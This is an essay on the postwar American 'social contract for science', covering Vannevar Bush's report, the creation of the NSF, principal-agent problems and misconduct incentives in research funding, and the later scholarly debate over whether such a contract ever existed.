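# The social contract for science and its renegotiation after the Cold War

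## The idea of a contract between science and the state

The social contract for science is an unwritten agreement between the United States government and American researchers, above all those in universities. The government pays for research and leaves scientists largely free to choose what to study and to judge the quality of the work. In return, the public expects later benefits such as medicines, weapons, industries and jobs. Officials and scholars have used the phrase for decades, sometimes to describe how American research funding works and sometimes to complain that one side no longer keeps its word.

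The wording people still quote comes from Harvey Brooks, a physicist who taught technology policy at Harvard. Brooks (1988), in *The Research University*, described "a promise of social benefits", which scientists gave in return for "an unusual degree of self-governance" and money that came "free of strings". He was reporting an existing usage, and wrote that Vannevar Bush's 1945 report to the president had "sometimes been called" a social contract. Nobody signed anything, as Margonelli (2025) points out in *No Longer Free of Strings*, and scholars dispute whether there was ever a contract. The terms are lopsided in any case. Scientists get money and freedom first, and anyone can see whether these have arrived, but the bargain does not specify what benefits are owed later, how large they should be or when they are due.

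The political scientist David Guston identified four elements of the bargain in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. They are that the federal government and the universities are partners in supporting basic research, that scientists who receive public money have integrity, that results turn easily into economic and other benefits, and that politics and science stay separate as institutions and as ideas.

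The partnership is an institution that one can observe. Integrity and easy translation are beliefs about how scientists behave and where inventions come from, and they could be false. The separation of politics from science is a rule of conduct for both sides. Politicians stay out of choosing projects and judging results, and scientists doing basic research are not responsible for its effects on society. Margonelli quotes the philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch, who describe a contract under which thinking about those effects would only distract from the pursuit of truth.

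### Basic research and the linear model

Basic research aims to understand something, without a particular use in view. The standard definitions come from the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide for statisticians on measuring research spending, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The manual defines applied research as work that also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical goal. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. A study of how a protein folds would usually count as basic research, and a search for a molecule that blocks the protein as applied research. Making that molecule into a pill that a factory can produce is experimental development.

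Whether research counts as basic or applied depends on its purpose, so the same experiment could be basic in one laboratory and applied in another. An official who visits a laboratory may therefore be unable to tell which kind of research the grant is paying for. Brooks noticed that some research in the best company laboratories of his day was as basic as any in a university by every definition "except possibly the motivation of the sponsor". The manual has a mixed category, oriented basic research, for work with a broad direction, such as saving energy, but no specific use in view.

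In the linear model, as described in *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006), innovation starts with basic research, moves on to applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. Godin calls the model's precise source nebulous. Brooks thought that readers had found the model in Bush's report, although its writers probably neither believed nor intended it.

The model is wrong as a general account of innovation. The OECD manual warns readers not to infer it from the order of the definitions, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead directly to a product. Brooks also treated the simple version as discredited, but he still held that technology needs a strong scientific base in the long run. He gave the example of biotechnology, which grew out of sustained public spending on molecular biology, a field that had seemed useless.

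The model matters to the contract because it simplifies the government's task. If new technology follows from good science "almost automatically", as Brooks put it, a government that wants technology need only fund good science. It does not have to choose uses for the research or worry about the factories, firms and skills that turn an idea into a product.

### The delegation problem

A government that wants scientific research has to rely on others to do it. "The problem of science policy is the problem of delegation", as Guston put it in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996). In principal-agent theory, which comes from economics, a principal needs a task done but cannot do it, and an agent takes it on. Guston's book *Between Politics and Science* (2000) gives the examples of a customer who relies on a greengrocer and a patient who relies on a physician. In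 publicly funded research, the government is the principal and the scientific community is the agent. More precisely, voters delegate to politicians, politicians to agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, and agencies to the researchers who win their grants, and the same problem can arise at each step.

The funder and the researcher know different things. The funder knows its own goals and budget, which it can hardly keep secret because legislators announce what they want in campaigns, bills and debates. The researcher knows how promising the idea is, how hard the laboratory worked, which measurements it discarded and whether the effect reappeared when the experiment was repeated. The funder sees only a proposal and, some years later, a paper. Researchers can also lack information about the funder. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) notes that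 applicants may be unsure what a grantmaker hopes to find in a proposal.

Ignorance does harm mainly when the two parties want different things, as they often do. The funder wants to support the best project, while each applicant may care mainly about getting money for their own. Once funded, applicants may prefer the most interesting or lucrative work to what the funder had in mind. Guston mentions an old laboratory habit called bootstrapping, in which researchers hold back money meant for one project and spend it on another, usually a more exploratory one.

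A research funder can run into problems before or after it makes an award, and economists take their names for both kinds from insurance. Adverse selection, the first kind, occurs when the principal chooses the wrong agent because it cannot tell good from bad beforehand. People who expect to fall ill are the keenest to buy health insurance, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Similarly, research applicants can put effort into a proposal's quality or into its persuasiveness, and an outsider will struggle to tell the two apart.

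The usual remedy is peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge proposals or papers. This gives the funder the knowledge it lacks, but the reviewers belong to the same pool of people who apply for the money. Van der Meulen (1997), in *S&T Indicators in Science Policy*, makes the broader point that governments depend on scientists even for advice about science policy. Brooks reported complaints that peer review favours established ideas and names, and he accepted that past winners have an advantage. He added that few if any of the critics had proposed a convincing alternative.

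Moral hazard arises after the award, when the recipient can do poor or dishonest work because the principal cannot observe it. Fire insurance gives the owner of a failing shop a reason to burn it down. Similarly, a grant gives its holder the opportunity to work carelessly, invent data or stray from the subject. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, add that the principal can also cheat by failing to deliver all the resources it agreed to provide, a possibility the literature tends to omit.

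In an ordinary market, prices make up for some of this. A shopper who knows nothing about growing tomatoes can still compare two stalls, and a stall that sells bad ones loses customers. Basic research has no comparable price. The government is nearly the only buyer, universities are nearly the only sellers, and what they exchange is hard to define. Carnehl and colleagues take deeper reasons from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Anyone can copy knowledge at almost no cost once it exists, much of its value goes to later researchers who build on it, and its worth is so uncertain that it takes a specialist to judge both the proposal and the finished work. Even if basic research had a price, that price would be a poor guide to its quality.

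Funders can pay on delivery when everyone can agree in advance on what counts as success. For example, the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Most basic research has no such agreed goal, so funders use grants, which Carnehl and colleagues describe as upfront payments "without contractible goals".

### Checking, punishment and professional norms

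A funder that cannot read quality off a price could try to catch bad work and punish it. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the penalty as two things that the public can choose. For concreteness, take a researcher who can gain *g* by cutting corners, say by leaving out the measurements that spoil a result. Somebody checks the work with probability *p*, and a check always finds the fault. A researcher whom the check exposes loses *F*. On average, cutting corners brings in *g* and costs *p* times *F*, so honesty pays only when

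*pF* > *g*.

Suppose the extra publication is worth 20,000 dollars to the researcher, and exposure would cost 200,000 dollars in lost salary and grants. The break-even chance of a check is then 10 per cent. At 15 per cent the expected loss is 30,000 dollars, and honesty is the better bet. At 2 per cent the expected loss is only 4,000 dollars, and the researcher who cuts corners comes out 16,000 dollars ahead. A harsher penalty could in principle make up for rare checks, but at 2 per cent it would have to exceed a million dollars, and at one in a thousand it would have to exceed 20 million, which is more than most scientific careers have to lose. (The sum assumes that the researcher keeps the gain even after exposure. If exposure wipes out the gain as well, the break-even chance drops slightly, to about 9 per cent.)

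Under the contract, *p* was close to zero. Insurers send physicians to examine applicants and investigators to look at suspicious fires, and they offer discounts for sprinklers. Guston writes that the federal government neither monitored researchers in this way nor paid for expensive incentives. *F* was also small, because scientists dealt with allegations of misconduct informally, if at all.

This was less careless than it sounds, because experts are hard to monitor. Guston's book chapter *Understanding the Social Contract for Science* cites Arrow on how much it can cost an ignorant principal to catch up with an expert agent. High costs of this kind create pressure for simple contracts without monitoring. Later writing on research fraud describes similar difficulties. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), a paper on protecting survey data, judges that auditing all research for manipulation would be impossible,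 and notes that future forgers can learn from each published exposure how to avoid the next one. Funders also put more effort into reviewing proposals than into evaluating finished projects, and *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) concludes that many violations go unnoticed as a result.

With so little checking, the contract relied on scientists' professional norms to close the gap between *g* and *pF*. If the harm to a researcher's conscience and self-respect from breaking those norms is equivalent to losing *m* dollars, honesty is the better choice when *pF* + *m* exceeds *g*. In the example with a 2 per cent chance of a check, *m* must exceed 16,000 dollars. Guston's encyclopedia entry *Social Contract for Science* treats the norms as the basis of the exchange, in which the public could grant scientists autonomy because scientists held to the standards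 of their group.

There is some evidence that *m* is real. *Cheat or Perish* (Le Maux, Necker and Rocaboy, 2016) used a survey of 934 economists, who reported which of 18 questionable practices they had engaged in and how satisfied they were with their lives. Those who admitted to more practices, or to worse ones, were somewhat less satisfied. This is consistent with a moral cost of cheating, although dissatisfied people may also be more willing to cheat. The difference in satisfaction looked smaller among economists who believed that misbehaviour was common in the top journals, but this evidence is thin because the direct test of whether belief changes the cost was not statistically significant. If the pattern does hold, it is a problem for a system that relies on norms, because each researcher's restraint would depend on what they believed about everyone else's, and a few cheats could weaken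 the norm for the rest.

Nor can a funder simply decide to raise *p*, because readers do most of the checking in science, after publication and for their own reasons. In *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct*, Lacetera and Zirulia (2011) built a model in which an author chooses between radical and incremental research, learns privately whether it has worked, and can fake a success if it has not. A reader then decides whether to check the published paper thoroughly. Radical claims attract more scrutiny, so authors fake them less often, and undetected fraud is concentrated in incremental papers, which few people check. Adding checks by editors does not always deter more fraud, because readers then check less. These results come from a model that generously assumes every thorough check succeeds, but they give a reason to doubt that known frauds are typical of the frauds that occur.

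Funders and scientists can also find it hard to settle on either trust or monitoring. Braun and Guston describe a game, devised by van der Meulen, in which the funder either trusts or monitors and the scientists either comply or slack. No combination is stable. When the funder trusts, scientists gain by slacking, which gives the funder a reason to monitor. Scientists then comply, which makes the monitoring a waste of money, so the funder goes back to trusting. Van der Meulen found that cooperation can last when the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, and that peer review, agreement on goals, competition among researchers and a funding agency between the two sides all help.

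### Integrity and productivity

A funder in this position needs assurance that the research is honest and that it leads to something useful. Guston calls these qualities integrity and productivity.

Integrity matters partly for practical reasons. A fabricated result can undermine the regulations, drugs or military hardware based on it, and it wastes the time of scientists who try to build on it. Guston sees a symbolic reason too. Liberal democracies have long held science up as a model of free people cooperating towards a common goal, and a public that cannot trust science may wonder what it can trust. To be productive, research must at least add to knowledge, and often it must also contribute to education, defence, health or the economy.

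A funder can have assurance of integrity without assurance of productivity, and vice versa. A scrupulous laboratory may produce nothing anyone uses, and the inequality above deals only with honesty. An auditor can compare a paper with its raw data within weeks, but that kind of audit can't show whether a finding will be useful, since the use may appear decades later and in a different field. The contract rested on the assumption that scientists' regulation of one another would guarantee integrity and that the linear model would guarantee productivity. In Guston's account, this trust was later replaced by joint monitoring and incentives, which he calls collaborative assurance.

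Honest and productive researchers have the reverse of the funder's problem, because they must convince people who cannot follow the work that it was worth paying for. The evidence needed to convince them changes with time and circumstance. Clean accounts, a list of publications or a portfolio of patents may satisfy one generation of legislators but not the next.

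## How the postwar arrangement was built, 1944 to 1963

### Research contracts in wartime

Before the Second World War the federal government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Plans for large-scale support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted an account of how their money was spent, as Gross and Sampat (2022) recount in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*. The war forced a settlement. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and a year later he placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush directed and which also took on medical research.

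At its first meeting the committee decided to hire universities and companies instead of doing the research itself. The yearly budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later, and by the time OSRD closed it had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), more than $330 million went to nonprofit institutions, mainly universities. Some contracts paid for whole laboratories, such as the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which worked on radar and employed over 4,000 people at its peak.

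A typical contract named a problem and a date for a final report, and left the method to the contractor. It ran for a short period, perhaps six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Researchers therefore had considerable day-to-day freedom and a strong incentive to use it well. For medical research, OSRD sent proposals to more than thirty committees of outside specialists, who gave each one a letter grade. Gross and Sampat describe this as an unprecedented use of peer review.

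OSRD also had to offer terms that universities and companies would accept. Geiger, a historian of American universities, describes the governing principle as "no-loss and no-gain", meaning that universities recovered their direct expenses and received an allowance for indirect costs such as buildings and administration. Patents caused more trouble because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. OSRD then offered contractors the first right to patent their inventions in exchange for giving the government a free licence for military use. It kept the original terms for medical research and for large university programmes such as radar, where the government had supplied much of the equipment and staff.

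Scientists ran their own projects under this system, but OSRD's scientific divisions set priorities together with military officers, and nearly all the work was applied. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. The wartime contracts gave universities two parts of the later bargain, public money and freedom of method, but not the freedom to choose the subject.

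### What Bush asked for

On 17 November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to ask Bush how to publish wartime discoveries as far as security allowed, how to continue the medical work, how the government could aid research by public and private organisations, and how to find and train young scientists. He hoped OSRD's methods could bring better health, new jobs and a higher standard of living in peacetime. Mazuzan (1994), in *The National Science Foundation*, writes that Bush manoeuvred to get the request, partly to counter a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore.

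Roosevelt died before the report was ready, and Bush sent it, as *Science—the Endless Frontier*, to President Harry Truman in July 1945. Bush (1945) began by noting that the army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. He argued that the medical advances behind this drop had drawn on prewar basic research. He called basic research "scientific capital", a fund from which practical applications had to come. Nobody could predict the results of any one project, he wrote, but it was "statistically" certain that some fraction would lead to highly useful discoveries.

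This is an argument for supporting many projects without requiring a stated use for each. It is less helpful for deciding how many to support, because Bush did not estimate the fraction or how long the discoveries would take.

Vannevar Bush gave several reasons why the government should pay for basic research. Americans had long applied basic discoveries made in Europe, which was now in ruins. Companies would not fund enough of this work, he argued, because it was "essentially noncommercial in nature". Between 1930 and 1940 industry and government had more than doubled their research spending, from $140 million to $309 million, but almost all of it went to applied work. Spending in colleges and universities had risen only from $20 million to $31 million. Endowments and private gifts, which had paid for much of the country's medical research, were shrinking.

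Bush did not want to carry OSRD's way of choosing subjects into peacetime. Progress on a broad front, he wrote, came from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". He set out five principles for any programme of support:

- Funding should be stable over a period of years.
- The people in charge should understand research and be chosen only for their interest in the work and their ability to promote it.
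- The agency should pay outside organisations and run no laboratories of its own.
- Universities and research institutes should keep control of their policy, staff, methods and the scope of their research.
- The agency should answer to the president and Congress.

Bush proposed a National Research Foundation covering medicine, the natural sciences, long-range military research and scientific education. The president would appoint about nine unpaid, part-time members from outside government, and the members would appoint the director. Bush accepted audits and budgets, but he wanted to exempt research contracts from competitive bidding, performance bonds and the usual detailed receipts. He argued that a research contract should be judged by what it added to knowledge, which depended on the talent in the laboratory. His approach to the delegation problem relied much more on choosing researchers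 well beforehand than on checks afterwards.

The budget was to start at $33.5 million and reach $122.5 million by the fifth year. Bush estimated that research in universities and institutes, including some applied work in the public interest, would need about $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million later. The later sum was more than one and a half times what colleges and universities had spent on research in 1940. Medical research would take another $5 million, rising to $20 million. A committee advising him proposed 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships, at about $30 million a year. In return, recipients would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could call up for scientific work in an emergency, but Bush attached no comparable duty to research grants.

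### The dispute with Kilgore

Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, had been introducing bills for a science agency since 1942. He was a small-town lawyer who admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science, but he had learned a good deal about it from wartime hearings. Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, describes Kilgore's plan as a social welfare approach. Kilgore wanted the government to plan research around purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to rural areas. His agency would support basic research, applied research and the social sciences. Bush, who according to Kevles regarded the social sciences as little more than political propaganda, left them out of his proposal.

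The two men also disagreed about where the money should go. Kilgore wanted to spread at least part of it geographically. Bush wanted to support the best investigators wherever they were, because he thought a small number of people make most of the progress in any field. Kevles thinks this view had considerable justification. But its consequences were already visible in OSRD's research spending, about 90 per cent of which had gone to ten states. A senator from a state with few research universities had good reason to expect that pattern to continue.

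On patents, Kilgore objected that the government was giving away ideas that taxpayers had paid for. *Whose Drugs Are These?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Bush feared government ownership would discourage companies from developing inventions. Bush's report proposed terms close to those OSRD had reached with industry. The government would normally receive a free licence for its own use and would take full ownership only in special cases.

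The hardest question was who would control the foundation. Kilgore wanted it to answer to elected officials. Bush wanted a part-time board, with scientists in the majority, to appoint the director, because he feared that any other arrangement would let politicians decide which research to support. He thought the public would still have control. In testimony quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, he told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", by which he meant responsible to Congress. But Congress, voting on a budget once a year, would have much less say over daily decisions than whoever appointed the director.

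### From the veto to the act of 1950

Congress passed a bill close to Bush's design in 1947, and Truman vetoed it on 6 August. His memorandum (Truman Library, 1947) described a foundation run by 24 part-time members who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Two part-time boards would thus stand between the president and the director. Truman wrote that this showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes".

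He also objected to a conflict of interest. Most of the members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants, so people would suspect favouritism even if the members were honest. Truman wanted part-time scientists to give advice and full-time officials, whom he could hold to account, to make the decisions. He could wait because Congress had given the foundation no new money, only the possibility of transfers from other agencies.

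Truman repeated his support for public funding of basic research three weeks later, when he welcomed a report from a board led by his assistant John Steelman. He endorsed its call for a science foundation and its heavier emphasis on basic and medical research (Truman Library, 1947). The Steelman report set a goal that industry, universities and government together should spend at least 1 per cent of national income on research and development by 1957. Unlike Bush's budget, this target covered the whole country's spending. The report also recommended federal help with university buildings and expensive equipment.

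Truman signed the National Science Foundation Act on 10 May 1950. The president would appoint both the director and a National Science Board of 24 part-time members, so Truman and Kilgore's side won on the question that had caused the veto. Bush's side got an agency devoted mainly to basic research and scientific education, with academic scientists and administrators dominating its board. Congress set no formula for sharing money among the states, and told the foundation only to avoid "undue concentration". The act covered the social sciences under the words "other sciences", which permitted support without requiring it. Mazuzan writes that "nebulous interpretive language" bridged the remaining differences. Patents were among these, and who should own inventions made with public money remained in dispute for another thirty years.

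In his signing statement, held by the Truman Library (1950), the president said there had never been significant disagreement about the objective, only about the means. He was right about whether to support science at all, but he passed over Kilgore's wish to plan research for social purposes, which Bush had rejected outright and the act largely left out.

### The agencies that paid for research

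While Congress argued, other agencies took over much of the work that Bush had intended for the foundation. The first was the navy, whose Office of Naval Research, established in 1946, had a naval officer at its head and a civilian chief scientist in charge of the research programme. The office supported a good deal of unclassified basic research that had little to do with ships, allowed scientists to publish their results, and had eminent researchers evaluate projects. Time reported early navy contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago, and noted scientists' fears that the navy would tell them what to do, though on the whole it did not. The National Science Foundation (NSF) later adopted many of the office's methods, and the office's chief scientist, Alan Waterman, became the NSF's first director.

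The Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime atomic bomb facilities in January 1947 and became a leading supporter of physics. The Public Health Service took over OSRD's role in medicine and began making grants to outside researchers through what became the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants were popular in Congress and soon had their own political constituency.

This left the NSF with a small part of the field. The NSF's *Important Historical Dates* gives its first budget as $225,000, enough to open an office. For fiscal 1952, its first full year of operation, it received $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for a first year, while NIH had about $58 million. The law also required the NSF to evaluate the research programmes of other agencies, and the Bureau of the Budget pressed it to do so. Waterman declined, partly because he expected larger and older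 agencies to resent being evaluated. As a result, nobody filled the central role Bush had planned.

The NSF established a routine for awarding grants. A researcher proposed a project, outside specialists reviewed it, and a programme officer chose among the good proposals, mainly on scientific merit. The grant went to the researcher's university, with up to 15 per cent for indirect costs. Most of the early awards went to a few universities, and critics objected. Conant, by then chairman of the board, replied that ten second-rate scientists could not do the work of one first-rate scientist.

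The military and atomic agencies had far more money. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, the defence research and development budget more than quadrupled, to $3.1 billion in fiscal 1953. Kevles estimates that about 90 per cent of federal research and development funds came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of this paid for development, such as turning a prototype into a finished weapon, so the figure exaggerates these agencies' importance to basic science. But they also dominated university research. The military supplied roughly a third of the federal research and development money that large research universities received, and the commission supplied most of the rest.

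Kevles nevertheless concludes that the system worked "pretty much as Bush had proposed". Defence officials listened to leading academics about what was worth studying, and grants went to the researchers their peers thought most capable. A physicist might see a grant as support for curiosity, while a later Defense Department directive called basic research an integral part of work "committed to specific military aims". As long as the budget kept rising, scientists and the department had little need to settle which description was correct.

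### Growth after Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans took it as evidence that they were falling behind in science and education, and that Soviet rockets might soon carry hydrogen bombs to the United States. In 1958 Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and science teaching. President Dwight Eisenhower appointed a White House science adviser. The NSF's appropriation jumped from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959, although it had been growing quickly before the launch.

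Federal spending on research and development rose from $3.9 billion in fiscal 1957 to about $16.5 billion in 1967, when it made up about 11 per cent of the federal budget. More than $2 billion of this went to basic research. The defence share fell from about three quarters to a little under half, largely because of the space programme and medical research. Military rivalry still helped to justify projects with no military use. In 1959, after a panel of physicists pointed to Soviet plans for a powerful particle accelerator, Eisenhower asked Congress for about $100 million to build one at Stanford. High-energy physics had little to do with bombs by then. Kevles describes the spending as a source of national prestige and as insurance in case the field unexpectedly produced something important to security.

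The Cold War thus gave legislators a reason to fund research besides the long-run benefits Bush had cited. A legislator who doubted that a given laboratory would produce a new industry could still vote to fund it to keep ahead of the Soviet Union.

### Loyalty and accounts

Scientists' autonomy had limits even in these years. In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy questioned the loyalty of academics who had applied for NIH grants, and NSF officials worried that their applicants would be next. In 1954, the year the government revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, the National Science Board announced that it would not knowingly support an avowed communist, but would otherwise continue to judge applicants by their competence and the merits of their proposals. It would not run security checks, partly because the NSF funded only unclassified research and partly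 because the grants went to institutions.

Mazuzan, the NSF's own historian, calls this a bold policy for its time, and Eisenhower extended it to the whole government two years later. It protected researchers from being investigated because of a rumour. But it also allowed the government to reject applicants for political beliefs unrelated to the quality of their research, which is hard to reconcile with a separation of politics and science.

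The other challenge concerned money. NIH appropriations rose from $46.4 million in 1950 to $736.5 million in 1962, and a House subcommittee under L. H. Fountain, a Democrat from North Carolina, spent more than two years studying how the agency managed its grants. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Administration of Grants by the National Institutes of Health* (1962) summarises the results, which appeared in April 1961. NIH sometimes committed fixed yearly sums to a project for eight years or more, then paid them on request without reviewing what the project needed. Researchers who ran short could ask for more, and in 1960 they received an extra $10.8 million. Grantees rarely returned money as unneeded. The committee wanted financial analysts to examine each budget and suggested that staff visit grantees about once a year. NIH agreed with nearly all the recommendations, but a year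 later the committee found that little had changed.

To test NIH's controls, investigators audited Public Service Research, a Connecticut company that had received about $400,000 for seven projects. Fountain listed their findings in *National Institutes of Health*, a statement to the House in July 1962. The company had used federal grants and contracts to buy almost all its office furniture, and then claimed a tax allowance for depreciation on equipment bought with NIH money. It had charged one project for the salary of an employee who did no research on that project. NIH had also paid the company 15 per cent for indirect costs when the true figure was 6.66 per cent.

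One commercial company is poor evidence about universities, which received most of the grants. Fountain answered that NIH did not know how its grantees spent their money, and so could not assure anyone that misuse was rare. His point was fair, because the system had hardly any checks. NIH's director had defended the system by saying that the key was choosing good people and good ideas, and that later budget adjustments were "essentially trivial" by comparison. Fountain called this view irresponsible.

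Fountain's committee said it was fully committed to giving investigators the greatest possible freedom in their research, and objected only to using that freedom as an excuse for careless accounts. But since scientists with NIH grants were pursuing projects of their own choice rather than work the government had ordered, Fountain saw no general obligation to pay the full cost. He urged the House to keep its 15 per cent limit on indirect costs, which the Senate had voted to remove.

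## Whether there was ever a contract

Neither Vannevar Bush nor John Steelman, whose report came out in 1947, two years after Bush's, called his plan a social contract. When Bush wrote about contracts, he meant legal ones, and he wanted to loosen the rules for them. He asked Congress to let his proposed foundation make contracts without competitive bidding and "with or without legal consideration". Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and in American law an agreement without it is not normally binding. Bush's report, the supposed founding text of the social contract, thus proposed letting the government pay for research without a definite promise in return.

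### Where the phrase came from

Guston thinks the phrase "social contract for science" could have grown out of either or both of two earlier ideas. Don K. Price, a scholar of science policy, wrote about the signed grants and contracts that tied universities to Washington, and saw in them a new kind of federalism. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman wrote about a social contract among scientists, meaning the professional relationship that keeps up their standards of conduct. The social contract for science has the same parties as Price's contracts, but is unwritten like Zuckerman's.

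Harvey Brooks replied to Guston in *Forum*, the letters section of *Issues in Science and Technology* (2000). He agreed that the phrase was not in Bush's report, and suggested that the idea had developed under two administrators, Emanuel Piore at the Office of Naval Research and later James Shannon at NIH. He quoted praise of Piore for getting admirals to support university scientists "irrespective of the importance of that research to the Navy". On this account, officials worked out the arrangement in practice and others named it afterwards.

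The name caught on in the 1980s and 1990s. Representative George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, was fond of it. In 1997 the ecologist Jane Lubchenco used her presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) to call for a new contract that would respond to human effects on the planet, and got a standing ovation. A world conference on science made a similar call two years later. By 2007 the policy scholar Elizabeth McNie had counted nearly a dozen proposals for reinventing the contract. Margonelli reports that all of them came from the scientists' side.

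Albert Teich, who directed science policy programmes at the AAAS, thought this was because the end of the Cold War had made scientists worry about their funding. He doubted that many people outside science, including the members of Congress who set research budgets, had ever heard of a contract. Rustum Roy of Pennsylvania State University wrote that in fifty years of watching academics write proposals, he had met very few who thought about a contract. When he asked them what they owed society, the question caused "some bewilderment".

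These are the impressions of two insiders, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that the phrase describes an agreement both parties knew they had made. Scientists seem to have talked about the contract most when they feared losing what it was supposed to guarantee.

### Agreement, myth or rhetoric

Guston bases his argument for a tacit agreement on assumptions that the Bush and Steelman reports shared about partnership, integrity, easy translation and separation from politics. He treats these assumptions as the terms of the bargain. Because the reports came from opposing political camps, it is reasonable to suspect a common understanding. Even Steelman, who worked for the president who had just vetoed Bush's foundation, concluded that "great reliance must be placed upon the intelligence, initiative, and integrity" of scientists. Guston adds that later disputes over loyalty, accounts,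 military relevance and the risks of genetic research changed some procedures but not the assumption that integrity and productivity were automatic.

The understanding was loose, however, because the people who believe in it list different terms. Brooks put peer review near the centre, while Guston leaves it out because there was no consensus for it just after the war. The philosophers Douglas and Branch describe a tacit agreement with three parts: the distinction between basic and applied research, the linear model, and the freedom of basic researchers from responsibility for the social effects of their work. They accept that practice never fully matched any of these.

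Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham reject the whole idea in *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, which appeared alongside Guston's essay in 2000. Social contract theory comes from Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined separate individuals giving up some freedom in exchange for security. Frodeman and Mitcham object that no such agreement was ever made, either at the founding of a society or between scientists and the government. They also object to the theory's picture of people as separate individuals, arguing that scientists were always part of society and had duties to others before they received any grants.

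Frodeman and Mitcham's most practical complaint is that a contract about public money covers only publicly funded science. It can help to decide whether taxpayers should pay for research on human cloning, but not whether anyone should clone humans. Irving Lerch of the American Physical Society put the government's share of American research in the physical sciences at about a third, so the contract would leave out most of that research. Frodeman and Mitcham would rather have scientists and citizens discuss the common good, and they compare the scientist to a physician, who will leave home on Christmas morning for a patient whose illness has suddenly worsened.

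Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher at Notre Dame, answered that almost no contract theorist thinks an explicit contract is necessary. If A behaves as a friend to B, and B accepts the friendship, B owes A something even though neither has signed anything. She added that Locke's individuals did have moral duties before any contract, and that a majority could use its own view of the common good to oppress everyone else. Her reply answers the objection that no contract ever took place. But B owes A something only if B knows that A is offering friendship, and it is not clear that legislators knew they were accepting anything beyond a budget request. Her reply also leaves the complaint about cloning unanswered, because that complaint concerns how much a contract would cover if there were one.

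The political scientist James Savage defended the phrase as useful. He wrote that a contract is made between equals, whereas a covenant, such as the one between God and the Israelites, is made between unequals. Talk of a contract had allowed academic scientists to claim the rights of an equal from a patron whose money they depended on, and it had helped protect them from arbitrary and political funding decisions. If they gave it up, they had no guarantee that Guston's collaborative assurance would replace it, and the government might instead use its full powers over them.

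This argument can hold even if the history is inaccurate, and Savage conceded much of the case against that history. He wrote that grants had always come with financial audits and that almost every science agency had long directed its money towards a mission. But the argument works only if officials recognise the claim. Savage thought the idea had taken hold among federal officials, while Teich thought legislators had never heard of it. Both could be right, since a grants officer deals with scientists every week and a member of an appropriations committee may see only the budget totals.

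Roger Pielke Jr., writing in Issues in Science and Technology (2020), examined the wording of Bush's report rather than the later phrase. In a 1970 memoir, Bush recalled that some members of Congress thought science meant gadgets. With them "it was well to avoid the word fundamental and to use basic instead", because they could easily see that physicists' work had been basic to the atomic bomb. According to Pielke, politicians heard a promise of research that was basic to health, jobs and security, while scientists heard one of research without practical ends. Both could therefore endorse the same sentence but expect different things from it. This may best explain how a bargain could seem to exist for so long when nobody had settled its terms.

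Pielke also thinks Bush's image of an endless frontier acted as a "sedative", a word he takes from the historian Patricia Limerick, and let scientists take credit for good outcomes without answering for bad ones. His evidence for this is weaker. He notes that American life expectancy has declined since 2014 while federal spending on health research grew by about 14 per cent. But life expectancy depends on many things besides research, so the comparison is little evidence of how responsible scientists feel.

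The argument was still going in November 2025, when the same magazine held an online panel, *Was Science's Social Contract "Just a Myth"?*, with Guston, Douglas, Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation and C. Brandon Ogbunu of Yale. The announcement paired Guston's view that the contract had died long ago with Douglas's remark that it was "a useful myth, but it was corrosive". Douglas had told Margonelli that the contract served as a shield that kept the money coming and politics out, but that a shield could also become a weapon. Calling it a myth does not contradict her work with Branch, since people can act for decades on an understanding that nobody ever agreed to. In the panel's chat, audience member Tim Clancy described the implicit contract as a compromise between Kilgore and Bush that gave both liberals and conservatives something to like in the NSF.

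### Freedom from responsibility

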